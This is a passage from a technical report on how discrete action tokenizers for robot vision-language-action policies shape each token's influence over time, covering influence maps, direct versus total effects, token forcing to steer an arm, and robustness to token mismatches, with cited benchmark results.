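Although every wave spans the chunk, the early tokens do most to determine the motion. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this by encoding demonstrations from the RoboCasa kitchen tasks and decoding only the first one, three, five or seven FAST tokens. They measured the average absolute error relative to the standard deviation of the original actions, and found that five tokens were enough for a reasonable reconstruction.

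This works because of the order of the list. Nothing follows the cut, so no coefficient moves to the wrong place, and the missing coefficients are mostly small. The argument for padding with zeros therefore holds here. If the list ran one dimension at a time, the first five tokens might describe little more than the first dimension or two.

The experiment was part of a method for choosing between several candidate action sequences from the same policy. The method scores each candidate by how far the policy's token predictions move when it no longer sees the instruction or the robot's state, and picks the one with the largest shift. Adding up this score over different numbers of tokens gave the following success rates on RoboCasa:

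| Tokens in the score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success over 24 tasks | 44.1% | 45.5% | 48.1% | 46.3% | 45.1% | 44.5% |

The best number of tokens seems to depend on the tasks. On SIMPLER-WidowX, a simulated set of four pick-and-place tasks, the first token alone gave 52.1%, the first five gave 50.3%, and all of them gave 49.0%. Including the late tokens made the choice worse on both benchmarks.

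Truncation shows how much detail the later tokens collectively add, not how far in time each one's influence reaches. An early and a late FAST token can both change all sixteen timesteps. The early one usually affects the motion more because its coefficients are larger, so an error in it can also be larger.

### One motion, several token sequences

The influence of a FAST token also depends on where BPE drew the boundaries. The eight integers of the small example, 6, −4, 3, 0, −1, 2, 0, 0, could be split into (6, −4), (3, 0), (−1, 2), (0, 0) or, if the vocabulary contains the necessary tokens, into (6), (−4, 3), (0, −1), (2, 0, 0). Both sequences decode to the same motion. The second token sets the slowest wave of x and of y in the first sequence, but the constant level of y and the slowest wave of x in the second, where replacing it can shift y by the same amount at every timestep. An influence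 map made from one sequence would therefore be wrong for the other. Anyone steering a robot by editing FAST tokens has the same problem.

*TOAST* replaces BPE with a unigram model so that a policy learns from varied splits. The model assigns each token a probability and scores a split by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. At each training step, *TOAST* randomly draws one of up to 64 high-scoring splits. On LIBERO, this made little difference with all the training data (91.4% success, against 90.9% with a single fixed split), but with a sixteenth of the data it raised success from 36.0% to 42.8%. On four tasks with a physical arm, with 60 to 200 demonstrations each, success rose from 35.0% to 50.8%.

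A policy trained this way has learned to use many splits, so it may generate one the encoder would not have chosen. The influence map should then start from the tokens the policy produced. The same DCT could have tokens that each change 16 commands or tokens that each change 64, depending only on how the vocabulary groups the coefficients. For comparing tokenizers, it therefore seems more useful to report the scores for single coefficients, which don't depend on the vocabulary, and the number of coefficients each token covers.

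## Learned codebook tokens

A learned token's effect depends on the trained weights of the network that decodes it, so its influence map doesn't follow from a formula as it does for a spline control point or a cosine wave. The network's structure shows which timesteps the token could affect, which gives an upper limit on its reach. To measure its actual reach, an analyst has to change tokens and decode them.

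### Three ways to quantize a vector

A learned tokenizer first compresses the chunk into one or more vectors, called latents, and its quantizer then turns them into tokens.

Vector quantization, as described earlier, picks the codebook entry e_j nearest to the latent z:

c = the j that minimizes ‖z − e_j‖

Suppose the latent is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The first entry is nearest, so the token is 1 and the decoder receives (1, 0). The training loss in *ActionCodec* consists of the reconstruction error and two terms that pull the codebook entries and the encoder's outputs towards each other. None of these three terms rewards a token for affecting few timesteps.

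Residual quantization uses further codebooks to encode what the first one missed. In the example, the remainder is (−0.1, 0.2), and an entry of (0, 0.2) in a second codebook would bring the sum to (1, 0.2), much closer to the original latent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *VQ-VLA*, use this method for robot actions:

r_1 = z, r_(i+1) = r_i − q_i(r_i), and the decoder receives Σ q_i(r_i)

Here q_i(r) is the entry of the ith codebook nearest to r. Because the entries from all levels add up to a single vector before decoding, a token from any level can reach the same commands. Later levels encode smaller remainders, so changing their tokens usually moves the commands less.

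Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) squeezes each component of the latent into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few levels, instead of learning a codebook. With five levels, the rule is round(2 tanh x), which gives −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. OAT, the ordered tokenizer of Liu and colleagues, rounds four components to 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, which makes 1,000 possible tokens. An analyst can move one component by one level to get up to eight close replacements for each token.

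That structure may help policies too. In an early version of NAT, the streaming tokenizer of Jawaid and colleagues, the success rate on LIBERO's long tasks was 69.3% with FSQ and 60.5% with residual quantization. They suspect that confusing two FSQ codes does less harm because codes that share most of their levels decode to similar latents, but they did not test this separately.

### What the architecture allows

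A convolutional layer computes each output from a few neighbouring inputs. If a decoder stacks L layers of odd width w, changing one latent can affect L(w − 1)/2 neighbours on each side. Suppose the running example has four latents, each covering four timesteps, and the layers have width 3. A change to the second latent can affect timesteps 1 to 12 after one layer and all sixteen after two. A short reach therefore requires a shallow decoder as well as narrow convolutions.

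Each output of an attention layer is a weighted average over all the inputs, so a single layer can connect every token to every timestep unless a mask blocks some connections.

The table applies this reasoning to five tokenizers. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* introduces CaTok, one of the five. The limits in the last two columns are this report's interpretation of the architectures.

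| Tokenizer | Tokens per chunk | Timesteps per chunk | Timesteps one token can affect | The same in seconds, at 20 commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VLA | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| ActionCodec | 16 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| CaTok | 16 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| OAT | 8 | 32 | 32 | 1.6 |
| NAT | 14 | 32 | 8 to 32 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

Each VQ-VLA token can affect the whole five-timestep chunk, regardless of the width of the tokenizer's convolutions. The encoder turns all five timesteps into one latent, the residual tokens add up to that latent, and the decoder builds every command from it. But the chunk is so short that NAT's most restricted tokens might still have a longer reach in seconds.

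Convolution seems to have helped VQ-VLA for other reasons. On LIBERO's long tasks, Wang and colleagues measured 60.0% success with the convolutional tokenizer and 53.4% with a simpler, fully connected one trained on the same data. The convolutional network was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

### Independent tokens can still overlap in time

*ActionCodec* uses a Perceiver as its tokenizer, a network in which a fixed set of learned query vectors gathers information from the input through attention. The paper recommends independent tokens, meaning that the encoder's queries don't exchange information with one another. This independence doesn't make the tokens local in time, because all sixteen still draw on the same second of motion, and every timestep in the decoder can draw on all sixteen tokens.

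Policies trained on the independent version succeeded more often on LIBERO-Goal than policies trained on versions whose queries exchanged information. They also made smaller errors after the experimenters scrambled one predicted token. But the policy then generated the remaining tokens, so the errors depended on how it reacted to the scrambled token as well as on the decoder.

The paper also recommends a high overlap rate, which is the share of tokens that stay the same when the chunk's window moves forward by one timestep. The rate was 72% for ActionCodec, 39% for binning and 19% for FAST. In a controlled comparison, policies trained with tokenizers whose overlap rates were 26%, 40% and 70% succeeded in 8.2%, 12.4% and 33.4% of trials, respectively, after 500 training steps.

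Like the share of tokens that change under noise, the overlap rate doesn't measure how far in time a token's influence reaches. Maximizing it might favour global tokens, because a token that described only timestep 8 would have to change whenever the command there changed noticeably, while a token for the general direction of a movement could stay the same.

ActionCodec's training also shows that an influence map is specific to one decoder. After the main training, Dong and colleagues freeze the encoder and first codebook, add residual codebooks, and train the decoder further. They then copy the improved decoder back into the single-codebook version. The tokenizer still assigns the same tokens to every chunk, but changing one of those tokens may have a different effect than before.

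### Ordered tokens can still be global

OAT's encoder uses register tokens, which are learned vectors that gather information from all 32 timesteps. In the decoder, each timestep has its own query, which draws on all eight tokens. The design therefore does not tie any token to a particular timestep.

Training with random truncation gives the tokens an order of importance. When Liu and colleagues decoded the first one, two, four or all eight tokens, the success rates on LIBERO were 11.7%, 39.8%, 46.4% and 56.3%. A version trained without truncation reached only 35.2% with all eight, less than the ordered version reached with four. A physical arm using fewer than four tokens often came close to success but failed at the final precise insertion. The later tokens evidently carry detail, but as with FAST, truncation doesn't show how far in time each token's influence reaches.

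Encoding a motion in temporal order does not guarantee that each token's influence is local. Liu and colleagues compared OAT with QueST, a tokenizer whose encoder uses convolution to compress 32 timesteps into eight latents in temporal order. They gave QueST the same decoder as OAT, so changing QueST's last token can still alter the first command.

CaTok orders its tokens by tying them to stages of decoding. Its decoder uses flow matching, which starts from a table of random numbers and gradually turns it into a plausible chunk. Let s be the stage, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk. With K tokens, the decoder ignores the first ⌊sK⌋ of them at stage s. If K is 16, token 1 acts only during the first sixteenth of the process, token 8 during the first half and token 16 throughout. The early tokens act only while the chunk is still mostly noise, which pushes them to encode its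 coarse structure.

The CaTok paper includes a single-token replacement test much like the one this report describes. It replaces one token with the token from the same position in another chunk, decodes, and measures the deviation at each stage, where a stage is a step in calculating the chunk, not a timestep in the motion. The resulting map is triangular because each token affects only the stages at which it is active. Although this map resembles that of a tokenizer whose tokens take effect one after another in time, a change made at an early stage carries through the rest of the calculation and can affect any command.

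A second test replaced one token with a neutral vector. Replacing early tokens mainly affected coarse information such as the state of the gripper, while replacing late ones affected details of the joint movements. This is some evidence of which action dimensions a token influences, but not of how far in time its influence reaches.

The map of stages may not describe the decoder that drives the robot, because CaTok's policy decodes each chunk in a single denoising step. If that step starts from pure noise, all sixteen tokens are active and the schedule has no effect. A map over timesteps would avoid this problem if it were made with the number of decoding steps the robot uses and the same starting noise in both decodings.

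Without tying the tokens to stages, the policy's average success on LIBERO fell from 95.9% to 91.4%. This and the truncation result for OAT suggest that a useful token order helps a policy even when the tokens have no assigned place in time. The size of the benefit is harder to judge because results conflict. In the CaTok comparison, OAT scored 57.1% on LIBERO and binning 68.7%, but Liu and colleagues found OAT far ahead of binning on the long tasks.

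### NAT limits influence in one direction

OAT, CaTok and NAT all use the word "causal", but only NAT uses it to refer to time. In NAT, each command depends only on the latents for its own stretch of motion and for earlier stretches. In OAT, "causal" means that each register draws only on earlier registers, and in CaTok it refers to the coarse-to-fine order.

The decoder needs three restrictions to keep later latents from affecting earlier commands. Its convolutions and its attention use only the current and earlier latents, and it normalizes each latent separately. If it rescaled all the latents by a shared average, a change near the end of the chunk could alter commands at the beginning.

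The 14-token version that Jawaid and colleagues use in their VLAs quantizes its four latents, of eight timesteps each, in four residual levels. The first level produces one token for every two latents, and the other three produce one token per latent, which makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 tokens. NAT arranges them in time order, with each shared token placed before the other tokens of the first latent it helps to build. The possible reach of each token follows from this arrangement:

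| Token | Latents it feeds directly | Timesteps it can affect | Number of timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1–32 | 32 |
| 2–4 | 1 | 1–32 | 32 |
| 5–7 | 2 | 9–32 | 24 |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | 17–32 | 16 |
| 9–11 | 3 | 17–32 | 16 |
| 12–14 | 4 | 25–32 | 8 |

Changing token 6 cannot affect timesteps 1 to 8, but it may affect any timestep from 9 to the end of the chunk. The attention window doesn't shorten this range, because it covers eight latents and the chunk has only four. Averaged over the 14 tokens, a token can affect at most 20.6 timesteps, nearly two thirds of the chunk.

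Using more tokens hardly lowers that average. NAT's standard version, with 28 tokens and eight latents of four timesteps each, has an average limit of 18.3 timesteps. To guarantee a short reach, the decoder would also have to stop each latent from affecting later commands. In the 14-token version, if every command depended only on its own latent, twelve tokens would be limited to eight timesteps and the two shared tokens to sixteen. The trained decoder may already behave almost like this, but confirming it would require an influence map.

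While the robot finishes one chunk, NAT can encode the remaining commands as the start of the next chunk, fix their tokens, and let the policy generate the rest. The one-sided guarantee means the new tokens cannot change those commands. In the fine-tuned VLA, this roughly halved the average jump between chunks, from 0.126 to 0.065 on the normalized scale. The typical change between two commands within a chunk was 0.031.

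There is little evidence that the causal guarantee itself makes a policy more successful. On LIBERO's long tasks, a non-causal version of NAT, in which any token could affect any command, succeeded in 77.5% of trials and the causal version in 75.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

Nor did success follow the length of time that each token feeds directly. Jawaid and colleagues tested several ways of dividing latents among levels, including three with 14 or 15 tokens:

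| Latents per token at each level | Tokens | Average timesteps fed directly | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 (four latents) | 14 | 9.1 | 73.3% |
| 4, 2, 1 (eight latents) | 14 | 6.9 | 65.1% |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 (eight latents) | 15 | 8.5 | 61.1% |

The averages are this report's calculations. The layout with the shortest average came second, but the layouts also differ in how finely they encode each latent, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reach.

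For robots with two arms, NAT strictly limits which action dimensions a token can affect, because it encodes each arm as a separate chunk of up to seven dimensions. Changing a token for the left arm therefore cannot directly change any command for the right arm, although the policy may respond to the change when it generates later tokens.

### Testing tokens in pairs

The effect of a learned token can depend on the other tokens in the chunk. Residual tokens' codebook vectors are summed to form the latent, so replacing one token with a given alternative shifts the latent by the same amount whatever the others are. But the decoder is nonlinear, so the same shift can change the motion a lot from one starting latent and hardly at all from another.

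Suppose a decoder computes a command as tanh(v), where v is the sum of two tokens' contributions and starts at 0. Changing either token alone adds 1 to v and raises the command by 0.76. Changing both raises it by 0.96, rather than the 1.52 expected if the tokens acted independently, because tanh flattens as v grows.

To test a real decoder, this report suggests replacing two tokens separately and then together. Write f(a, b) for the decoded chunk with the original tokens a and b, and a′ and b′ for their replacements. The interaction is the joint change minus the sum of the two single changes:

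I = f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b)

The single-token maps predict the effect of changing both tokens if I is zero at every timestep and in every dimension. Otherwise, scores for individual tokens are incomplete, as in the example, where I is −0.56.

The interaction can also reveal influence that single-token tests miss. Suppose the command is zero until v exceeds 1 and then rises with it. Adding 1 to v through either token alone has no effect, so both tokens would look inactive, but changing them together raises the command by 1.

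For binned tokens, spline control points with fixed knots and single cosine coefficients, I is zero as long as no command hits a limit. It is generally nonzero for a neural decoder. Removing the exchange between queries, as ActionCodec does, wouldn't make it zero, because the weights in an attention layer must add up to 1 across all tokens, so changing one token can change how strongly the decoder weights the others.

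NAT's structure limits where interactions can occur. If one token belongs to the first latent and the other to the fourth, their interaction must be zero before timestep 25, because the fourth latent's token has no effect until then. From timestep 25 on, the interaction can take any value.

The test requires few decodings when codes are short. OAT's eight tokens form 28 pairs, so one set of replacements takes 37 decodings: the original, eight single changes and 28 paired changes. NAT's 14 tokens need 106. The test should be repeated with other replacements and chunks, since an interaction may appear only in some of them. Three tokens may also have a joint effect that testing pairs would miss.

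Squaring the entries of I gives an interaction map, which the analyst can score like any other map. Two tokens might each mainly affect four timesteps while their interaction spreads across sixteen. When interactions are large compared with the joint changes, a token's score is best read as an average over the contexts tested, together with the range of scores across those contexts.

### A hypothesis from images

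Research on images suggests that the number of tokens could change the shape of each token's influence. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) compressed into tokens the features that a pretrained vision model computes for 256 patches of an image. They set one token at a time to zero, measured how much each patch's reconstructed features changed, and averaged the results over 10,000 images.

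With 32 tokens, most tokens affected a compact region of the image, although the design didn't assign tokens to regions. With 16 tokens, most affected a horizontal stripe across the whole image, and reconstruction was noticeably worse. At the same total size of 2,048 numbers, the error score rose from 0.97 with 32 tokens to 1.19 with 16, whereas going from 64 tokens to 32 had made almost no difference.

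Calvo-González and Fleuret tentatively suggest that a token can save space by describing a compact region, because nearby patches have similar features. With too few tokens to cover the image this way, the network may use stripes instead, which make poorer use of the similarity between vertically adjacent patches.

Averaged across images, the effect of one token in the 32-token model seemed to cover the entire image. In individual images, its effect was concentrated in the background, whose location varies. This is the averaging problem described earlier for action tokens.

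An action chunk also has two axes, time and action dimension, so fewer tokens might produce similar shapes. One kind of stripe would cover all dimensions for a few timesteps, giving a high dimension spread and a short reach. Another would cover one dimension for the whole chunk, giving a low spread and a long reach. This is only a hypothesis, because the image tokens were continuous vectors instead of codebook entries, and smooth motion may compress differently from image features. A few slow waves can describe most of a smooth movement, so a network might learn global tokens however many it has.

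Cutting the number of tokens from 14 to 7 lowered NAT's success rate on LIBERO's long tasks from about 75% to 55% and raised its reconstruction error from 0.025 to 0.040. But NAT's layout ties each latent to a fixed stretch of time, so halving the tokens doubled that stretch from eight timesteps to sixteen. Accuracy could have fallen without any change in what the network learned about dividing up the motion.

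OAT would be a better test because its decoder lets every token affect any timestep. Liu and colleagues have already trained it with one, two, four and eight tokens on chunks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 timesteps, but they compared only success rates. Influence maps for those sixteen models would show whether each token influences more of the chunk when there are fewer tokens, and whether the change is gradual or sudden.

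## When the policy keeps writing after the changed token

The influence maps so far describe how the decoder's output changes when one token changes and the others stay fixed. But an autoregressive policy conditions its later predictions on the changed token, so the tokens that follow may change too. A binned token that the decoder maps to a single command can therefore alter the rest of the chunk through the policy.

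### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of a token is the change in the motion when an analyst alters that token and holds all the others fixed. The total effect is the change when the policy generates the later tokens anew after the alteration. Write f for the decoder and z_1 to z_L for the tokens, and suppose the analyst replaces z_i with z_i′:

direct effect = f(z_1, …, z_i′, z_i+1, …, z_L) − f(z_1, …, z_L)

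total effect = f(z_1, …, z_i′, z̃_i+1, …, z̃_L) − f(z_1, …, z_L)

The tilde marks tokens that the policy generated after z_i′. All the influence maps in the earlier sections show direct effects, and so does Yang and colleagues' perturbation gain. Yang and colleagues call the gain "local rather than causal", presumably because it describes how the decoder responds to small shifts, not what happens once a policy reacts to them.

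This report suggests measuring both effects as follows.

1. Give the policy an observation, let it generate a chunk, and store the tokens and the random numbers used to sample them.
2. Decode the tokens to get the clean reference.
3. Replace one token, keep the others, and decode. The difference from the reference is the direct effect.
4. Make the same replacement, let the policy generate every later token with the stored random numbers, and decode. The difference is now the total effect.
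5. Repeat with other observations, positions and replacements, and score both sets of maps.

Without the stored random numbers, the analyst would mistake chance differences for the replaced token's influence. For example, if the policy picks between two equally likely tokens at some later position, whatever came before, fresh draws would disagree half the time. Sampling usually means drawing a number between 0 and 1 and taking the token whose slice of the probability scale contains it, so the same number gives the same token as long as the probabilities stay the same. With a learned codebook, a slight shift in the probabilities can put the same number in the slice of an unrelated token. Adding stored random noise to each token's log-probability and taking the token with the highest total (the Gumbel-max method) is safer, because a slight shift then changes the choice only when the top two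 totals are nearly tied. A policy that always takes its most likely token needs no random numbers. In every case, replacing a token with itself should give an effect of exactly zero, which is an easy check on the software.

How far the total effect can spread depends on the order of the tokens. In the running example, binned tokens are listed timestep by timestep, so replacing token 52 can change its own command and the 60 after it, over timesteps 8 to 16, but no earlier ones. With FAST, each token spans the whole chunk, so regenerated tokens can change any timestep, and the new sequence may also have a different length. The direct and total effects are equal for the last token of any sequence and for every token of a policy that predicts the whole chunk in a single pass, as some BEAST models do.

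### A small binned example

Suppose a policy outputs absolute commands for one action dimension over four timesteps, ignoring rounding to bins. It has learned to set each command to 0.2 plus half the previous one, so if it starts at 0.4, it keeps producing 0.4. An analyst then changes the second token so that it represents 0.8.

| | Timestep 1 | Timestep 2 | Timestep 3 | Timestep 4 | Reach (threshold 0.05) | Effective timesteps |
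|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | |
| Other tokens held fixed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Later tokens regenerated | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.6 |

The decoder is the same in both tests, so the extra reach comes entirely from the policy. If the policy copied the previous command, as Pertsch and colleagues found with binned tokens at high sampling rates, the last three commands would all be 0.8 and the total effect would score 3 effective timesteps.

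A longer total reach isn't always worse. Suppose the commands are delta actions and the changed token moves the hand 4 millimetres too far. With the other tokens fixed, the hand stays 4 millimetres off for the rest of the chunk. If the policy instead shortens its next command by 4 millimetres, two commands change rather than one, but the hand is off course for only one timestep.

Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case of dependence on earlier tokens. Their chunks of 8 timesteps and 7 action dimensions need 56 binned tokens. In a variant called Prefix-Bin, the policy predicts only the first eight, and a lookup table built from the demonstrations supplies the other 48. Changing one of the eight can replace nearly the whole chunk, even though each token still sets only one dimension at one timestep. On the simulated Robomimic tasks, Prefix-Bin succeeded in 51.0% of trials when the robot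 executed four commands at a time, compared with 67.7% for ordinary binning. With eight commands at a time, the figures were 28.1% and 68.6%.

The table worked because nearly every full sequence in the demonstrations had its own eight-token opening (179,621 different openings for 179,622 different sequences). Chen and colleagues conclude that a short prefix determines most of the code. That is true of the recorded data, but eight tokens with 256 levels each allow about 18 billion billion openings, so almost any two recorded chunks would differ in their first eight tokens even if the rest of the motion were unpredictable. When the policy ran, only 10 of its 116,977 predicted openings were in the table, and the nearest entry had to stand in for the others. Unique openings therefore don't show how strongly an ordinary policy's later tokens depend on one early token.

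### Steering an arm by forcing tokens

Chan and Kao changed tokens in a working policy's output and let the policy generate the tokens that followed. They used π0-FAST on a Franka Panda arm without further training. Each action chunk has 10 timesteps and 8 action dimensions, and took 8 to 36 FAST tokens, including two that mark the end.

A user presses a key for left, right, forward, backward, up or down. The software turns this direction into a hand velocity, converts that to joint velocities, extends them to the length of the chunk and encodes the result as steering tokens with FAST. It then forces some of these tokens into the policy's sequence. The policy samples the other tokens, using the camera images, the instruction and the forced tokens.

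To find out how many tokens to force, Chan and Kao placed a bowl under the gripper and a block on each of four sides. The instruction was to pick up "the block" and put it in the bowl, without specifying which one. They steered towards one block at 1 metre per second for one second. The steering rate is the proportion of trials in which the arm picked up and placed the intended block. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the hand travelled, averaged over successful trials.

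| Tokens forced, from the start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering rate | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Path efficiency | 0.724 | 0.663 | 0.602 | 0.564 |

With four blocks, a policy without any preference would pick the intended one a quarter of the time, so forcing one token had little effect, but forcing two was enough. The success rates are consistent with 16 trials per setting. If that is the number, the drop to 0.94 is a single failed trial and isn't meaningful. Path efficiency fell more steadily, and Chan and Kao also saw the hand overshoot the block when they forced more tokens. They explain this as the policy having less room to refine the motion. The path efficiency comparison with one token is shaky because the one-token average covers only the minority of trials that succeeded.

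Chan and Kao next forced a window of two tokens, starting at the first, second, third or fourth token. The later the window started, the less often the arm went to the intended block, although it still put a block in the bowl about as often. They attribute this to FAST's ordering, which puts low frequencies first.

A simpler explanation is that the later steering tokens may contain no direction to follow. If the software repeats the same joint velocities at all ten timesteps, the cosine transform of each dimension has only a constant term, so at most 8 of the 80 coefficients are non-zero, and these all come first in the list. The later tokens would then mostly represent zeros. Forcing them would also flatten the bends that the policy might have added, which fits the falling path efficiency. This explanation is this report's inference. A steering signal that curved or changed speed would test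 it, because the later tokens would then encode part of the motion.

If the window starts late, the policy writes the opening tokens, which may already commit the motion to another block. FAST tokens also cover varying numbers of coefficients, so a steering token placed after the policy's own tokens may apply to different coefficients from the ones it encoded.

### Why the steering rate doesn't measure locality

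The steering rate measures a token's influence on the outcome of a task. Each trial counts only as a success or a failure, so the rate doesn't show which timesteps changed. A small push near the start, which could come from a token that sets one command, may bring the hand closer to the left-hand block, and new camera images then lead the policy to complete the task. Conversely, a token that slightly changes every command in the chunk may not affect which block the policy chooses.

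The experiment forces up to six tokens together for a second and then lets the policy continue by itself, so it also does not isolate one token or one chunk. At the usual control rate of this kind of robot, a second is longer than a single ten-step chunk. To measure direct effects with the same set-up, one would save each unforced token sequence, replace one token with a steering token, and decode the result without letting the policy continue.

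The tokens after the forced ones also depended on the scene, so a total effect measured on one image may not hold for another. Chan and Kao forced the same two opening tokens for each direction in 20 random arrangements of blocks, 80 trials in all. They measured the entropy of each later prediction, which is low when the policy strongly favours a few tokens. Entropy was fairly low for the token right after the forced pair, rose sharply for the next one, and fell again late in the sequence. It measures how varied the continuations were, not how much they differed from what the policy would have generated without steering.

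This ability to continue is the main attraction for users. On two instructions that named a particular block, π0-FAST always picked up the wrong one. Steering raised success to 100% while forcing less than a quarter of the tokens. Seven people then steered the arm through household tasks, with each key press forcing four tokens. They put a toy banana in a drawer and closed it in 72.5% of trials, compared with 10.0% without steering, and the median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. When the task was to swap two sponges between plates, the score, which gives a third of the credit for each correct move, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The policy never completed a swap without steering. Chan and Kao observed that the arm closed the drawer gently, although the key commanded a fixed speed that would probably have slammed it. They attribute this to the tokens that the policy generated after the forced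 ones. If they are right, the total effect of the forced tokens was milder than their direct effect.

### Sequences the demonstrations don't contain

If the policy continues after the changed token, the result depends on whether the decoder can handle the tokens the policy generates. Policies trained on the 22 learned tokenizers of Chen and colleagues often generated token combinations absent from the training data, and restricting the policies to combinations found there usually lowered their success rates. The restriction also moved the predicted actions further from the held-out demonstrations in 64 of 66 tokenizer–task pairs, and changed nothing in the other two, which had degenerate codes.

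To work out when such predictions are harmful, Chen and colleagues split the error of a predicted chunk into parts:

expected error = E_match + (1 − p) × M

Here p is the probability that the policy predicts exactly the demonstration's tokens, E_match is the contribution from exact matches, and M is the average error when at least one token differs. They then distinguish three cases.

- In a match, the decoder receives the tokens that the encoder chose, so the error is the ordinary reconstruction error. Tokenizer training reduces this directly.
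- In a benign mismatch, the tokens encode a different recorded action that would also be acceptable in the current situation. The error is then at most the distance between the two actions plus a reconstruction error.
- Every other prediction is an uncontrolled mismatch. It may still decode to a good motion, but the training losses don't guarantee it.

The proof for sequences never seen in training is short. Take any decoder and add a large constant to its output for all of those sequences, leaving the rest alone. The reconstruction loss doesn't change, because it never involves those sequences. The policy's loss doesn't change either, because it compares tokens and never decodes them. Yet the error of the unseen sequences can be as large as one likes. (A limit on the range of commands would cap it.)

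The policy's loss sets an upper limit on how often mismatches occur, but in practice the limit is too high to be useful. If the policy always takes the most likely token, the probability of a mismatch is at most the loss divided by 0.69. Chen and colleagues list validation losses of about 1.4 to 9.6 for their Robomimic policies, which put the limit above 1 and so would allow a mismatch every time.

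The split also shows that temporal locality might help when a policy gets one binned token wrong and the rest right, because the mistake is confined to one command. But if the wrong token leads the policy to a different continuation, many tokens no longer match, and the local decoder gives no protection. Whether the new continuation is acceptable then matters more than how far the first mistake reaches.

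### The worst of many samples

An average can hide rare but severe errors, so Chen and colleagues also looked at the worst case. For each held-out observation, they sampled up to 2,048 token sequences from the policy, discarded exact matches, decoded the rest and recorded the largest error. If one mismatch in a hundred decodes badly, a single sampled mismatch will probably miss the problem, but 100 will include at least one bad case about 63% of the time.

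They used this test to check Token Perturbation, the training on swapped tokens described earlier. Adding it to an otherwise identical training method lowered the error of the policy's most likely prediction by 0.009 on average, and the worst error among 2,048 samples by 0.031. The worst error fell in 61 of 66 tokenizer–task pairs. For comparison, control on these tasks starts to suffer at a reconstruction error of roughly 0.04. For tokenizers with plain vector quantization, however, the worst error rose on average.

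The test is a limited measure of danger. It compares each sample with one demonstration, so passing an obstacle on the left counts as a large error if the demonstrator passed it on the right, and drawing more samples makes such alternatives more likely. Chen and colleagues also ran their main robot trials with the most likely tokens instead of sampled ones, so many of the worst cases would never have run on the robot. The error is also averaged over the chunk, and keeping the squared change at each timestep would show whether the worst samples fail at one moment or throughout.

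Chen and colleagues combine Token Perturbation with Token Balance Regularization in a method they call ProAct. The regularization adjusts the tokenizer's training updates so that the encoder learns different features of the action at more even speeds. The intended result is that small, irrelevant differences between demonstrations less often lead to different tokens, which makes the tokens easier to predict. On Robomimic, average success over 20 of the tokenizers was as follows (two that failed completely under ordinary training are left out):

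| Tokenizer training | Executing 4 commands at a time | Executing 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| With Token Perturbation | 72.0% | 67.9% |
| With Token Balance Regularization | 73.8% | 69.2% |
| ProAct (both) | 74.5% | 72.3% |

Across three simulated benchmarks, ProAct raised average success by 10.4 points with four commands and 11.3 with eight. With a pretrained vision-language model as the policy, average success on LIBERO rose from 26.2% to 48.1%, and successes on a physical UR5 arm rose from 56 to 166 in 300 trials. Some combinations got worse, including one convolutional tokenizer that fell from 48.0% to 23.3% on the RoboTwin benchmark. Chen and colleagues trained each tokenizer only once, so individual differences are less reliable than the averages.

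Robustness to wrong tokens accounts for only part of these improvements, because the regularization alone helped slightly more than Token Perturbation did. Neither method is designed to shorten a token's reach. Token Perturbation trains the decoder to change the motion less when a token changes to a nearby one. This should lower the gain, but the smaller change could still affect the whole chunk.

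### Drawing the replacement from the policy

The replacement rules discussed earlier, such as using a neighbouring value or a random code, don't reflect which mistakes the policy makes. An analyst could instead draw the replacement from the policy's prediction at that position. Suppose the policy gives the original token a probability of 0.7 and two others 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving out the original, the analyst would pick the first alternative two thirds of the time and the second one third. The map then describes errors the policy could make, in roughly the proportions it would make them.

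Some evidence suggests that harsh artificial errors are a poor substitute for the policy's own mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained ten of their tokenizers on the worst of eight random perturbations instead of a single random one. Average success on the Can task was 1.4 to 3.9 points lower. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the hardest perturbation may not resemble a mistake the policy is likely to make.

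In *PoLAR*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined a policy's actual mistakes. Their tokens describe the change between two camera images, with one token for how much changes and four for what kind of change it is. A separate network turns these tokens into robot commands. For the tokens that the policy predicted wrongly, they measured how far the vectors were from the correct ones and how large the resulting action error was.

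| Tokenizer | Distance between token vectors | Error in the decoded action |
|---|---|---|
| PoLAR | 0.311 | 0.143 |
| Version without separate amount and kind | 0.447 | 0.238 |
| UniVLA, an earlier method | 0.689 | 0.191 |

PoLAR did best on both measures. Of the other two, UniVLA's wrong tokens were much further from the correct ones but caused smaller errors in the action. The distance between vectors, which the nearest-vector replacement rule relies on, therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect on the motion. Jeong and colleagues report the overall size of the error but not its timing, so their test doesn't measure reach.

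A replacement token that is plausible on its own may still clash with the tokens after it. If a policy could pass an obstacle on either side, its second choice for an early token might begin a path to the left while the remaining tokens, held fixed, continue to the right. The direct effect would then be measured on a motion the policy would hardly ever produce. Regenerating the later tokens avoids the clash, but the result then includes the policy's reaction to the changed token.

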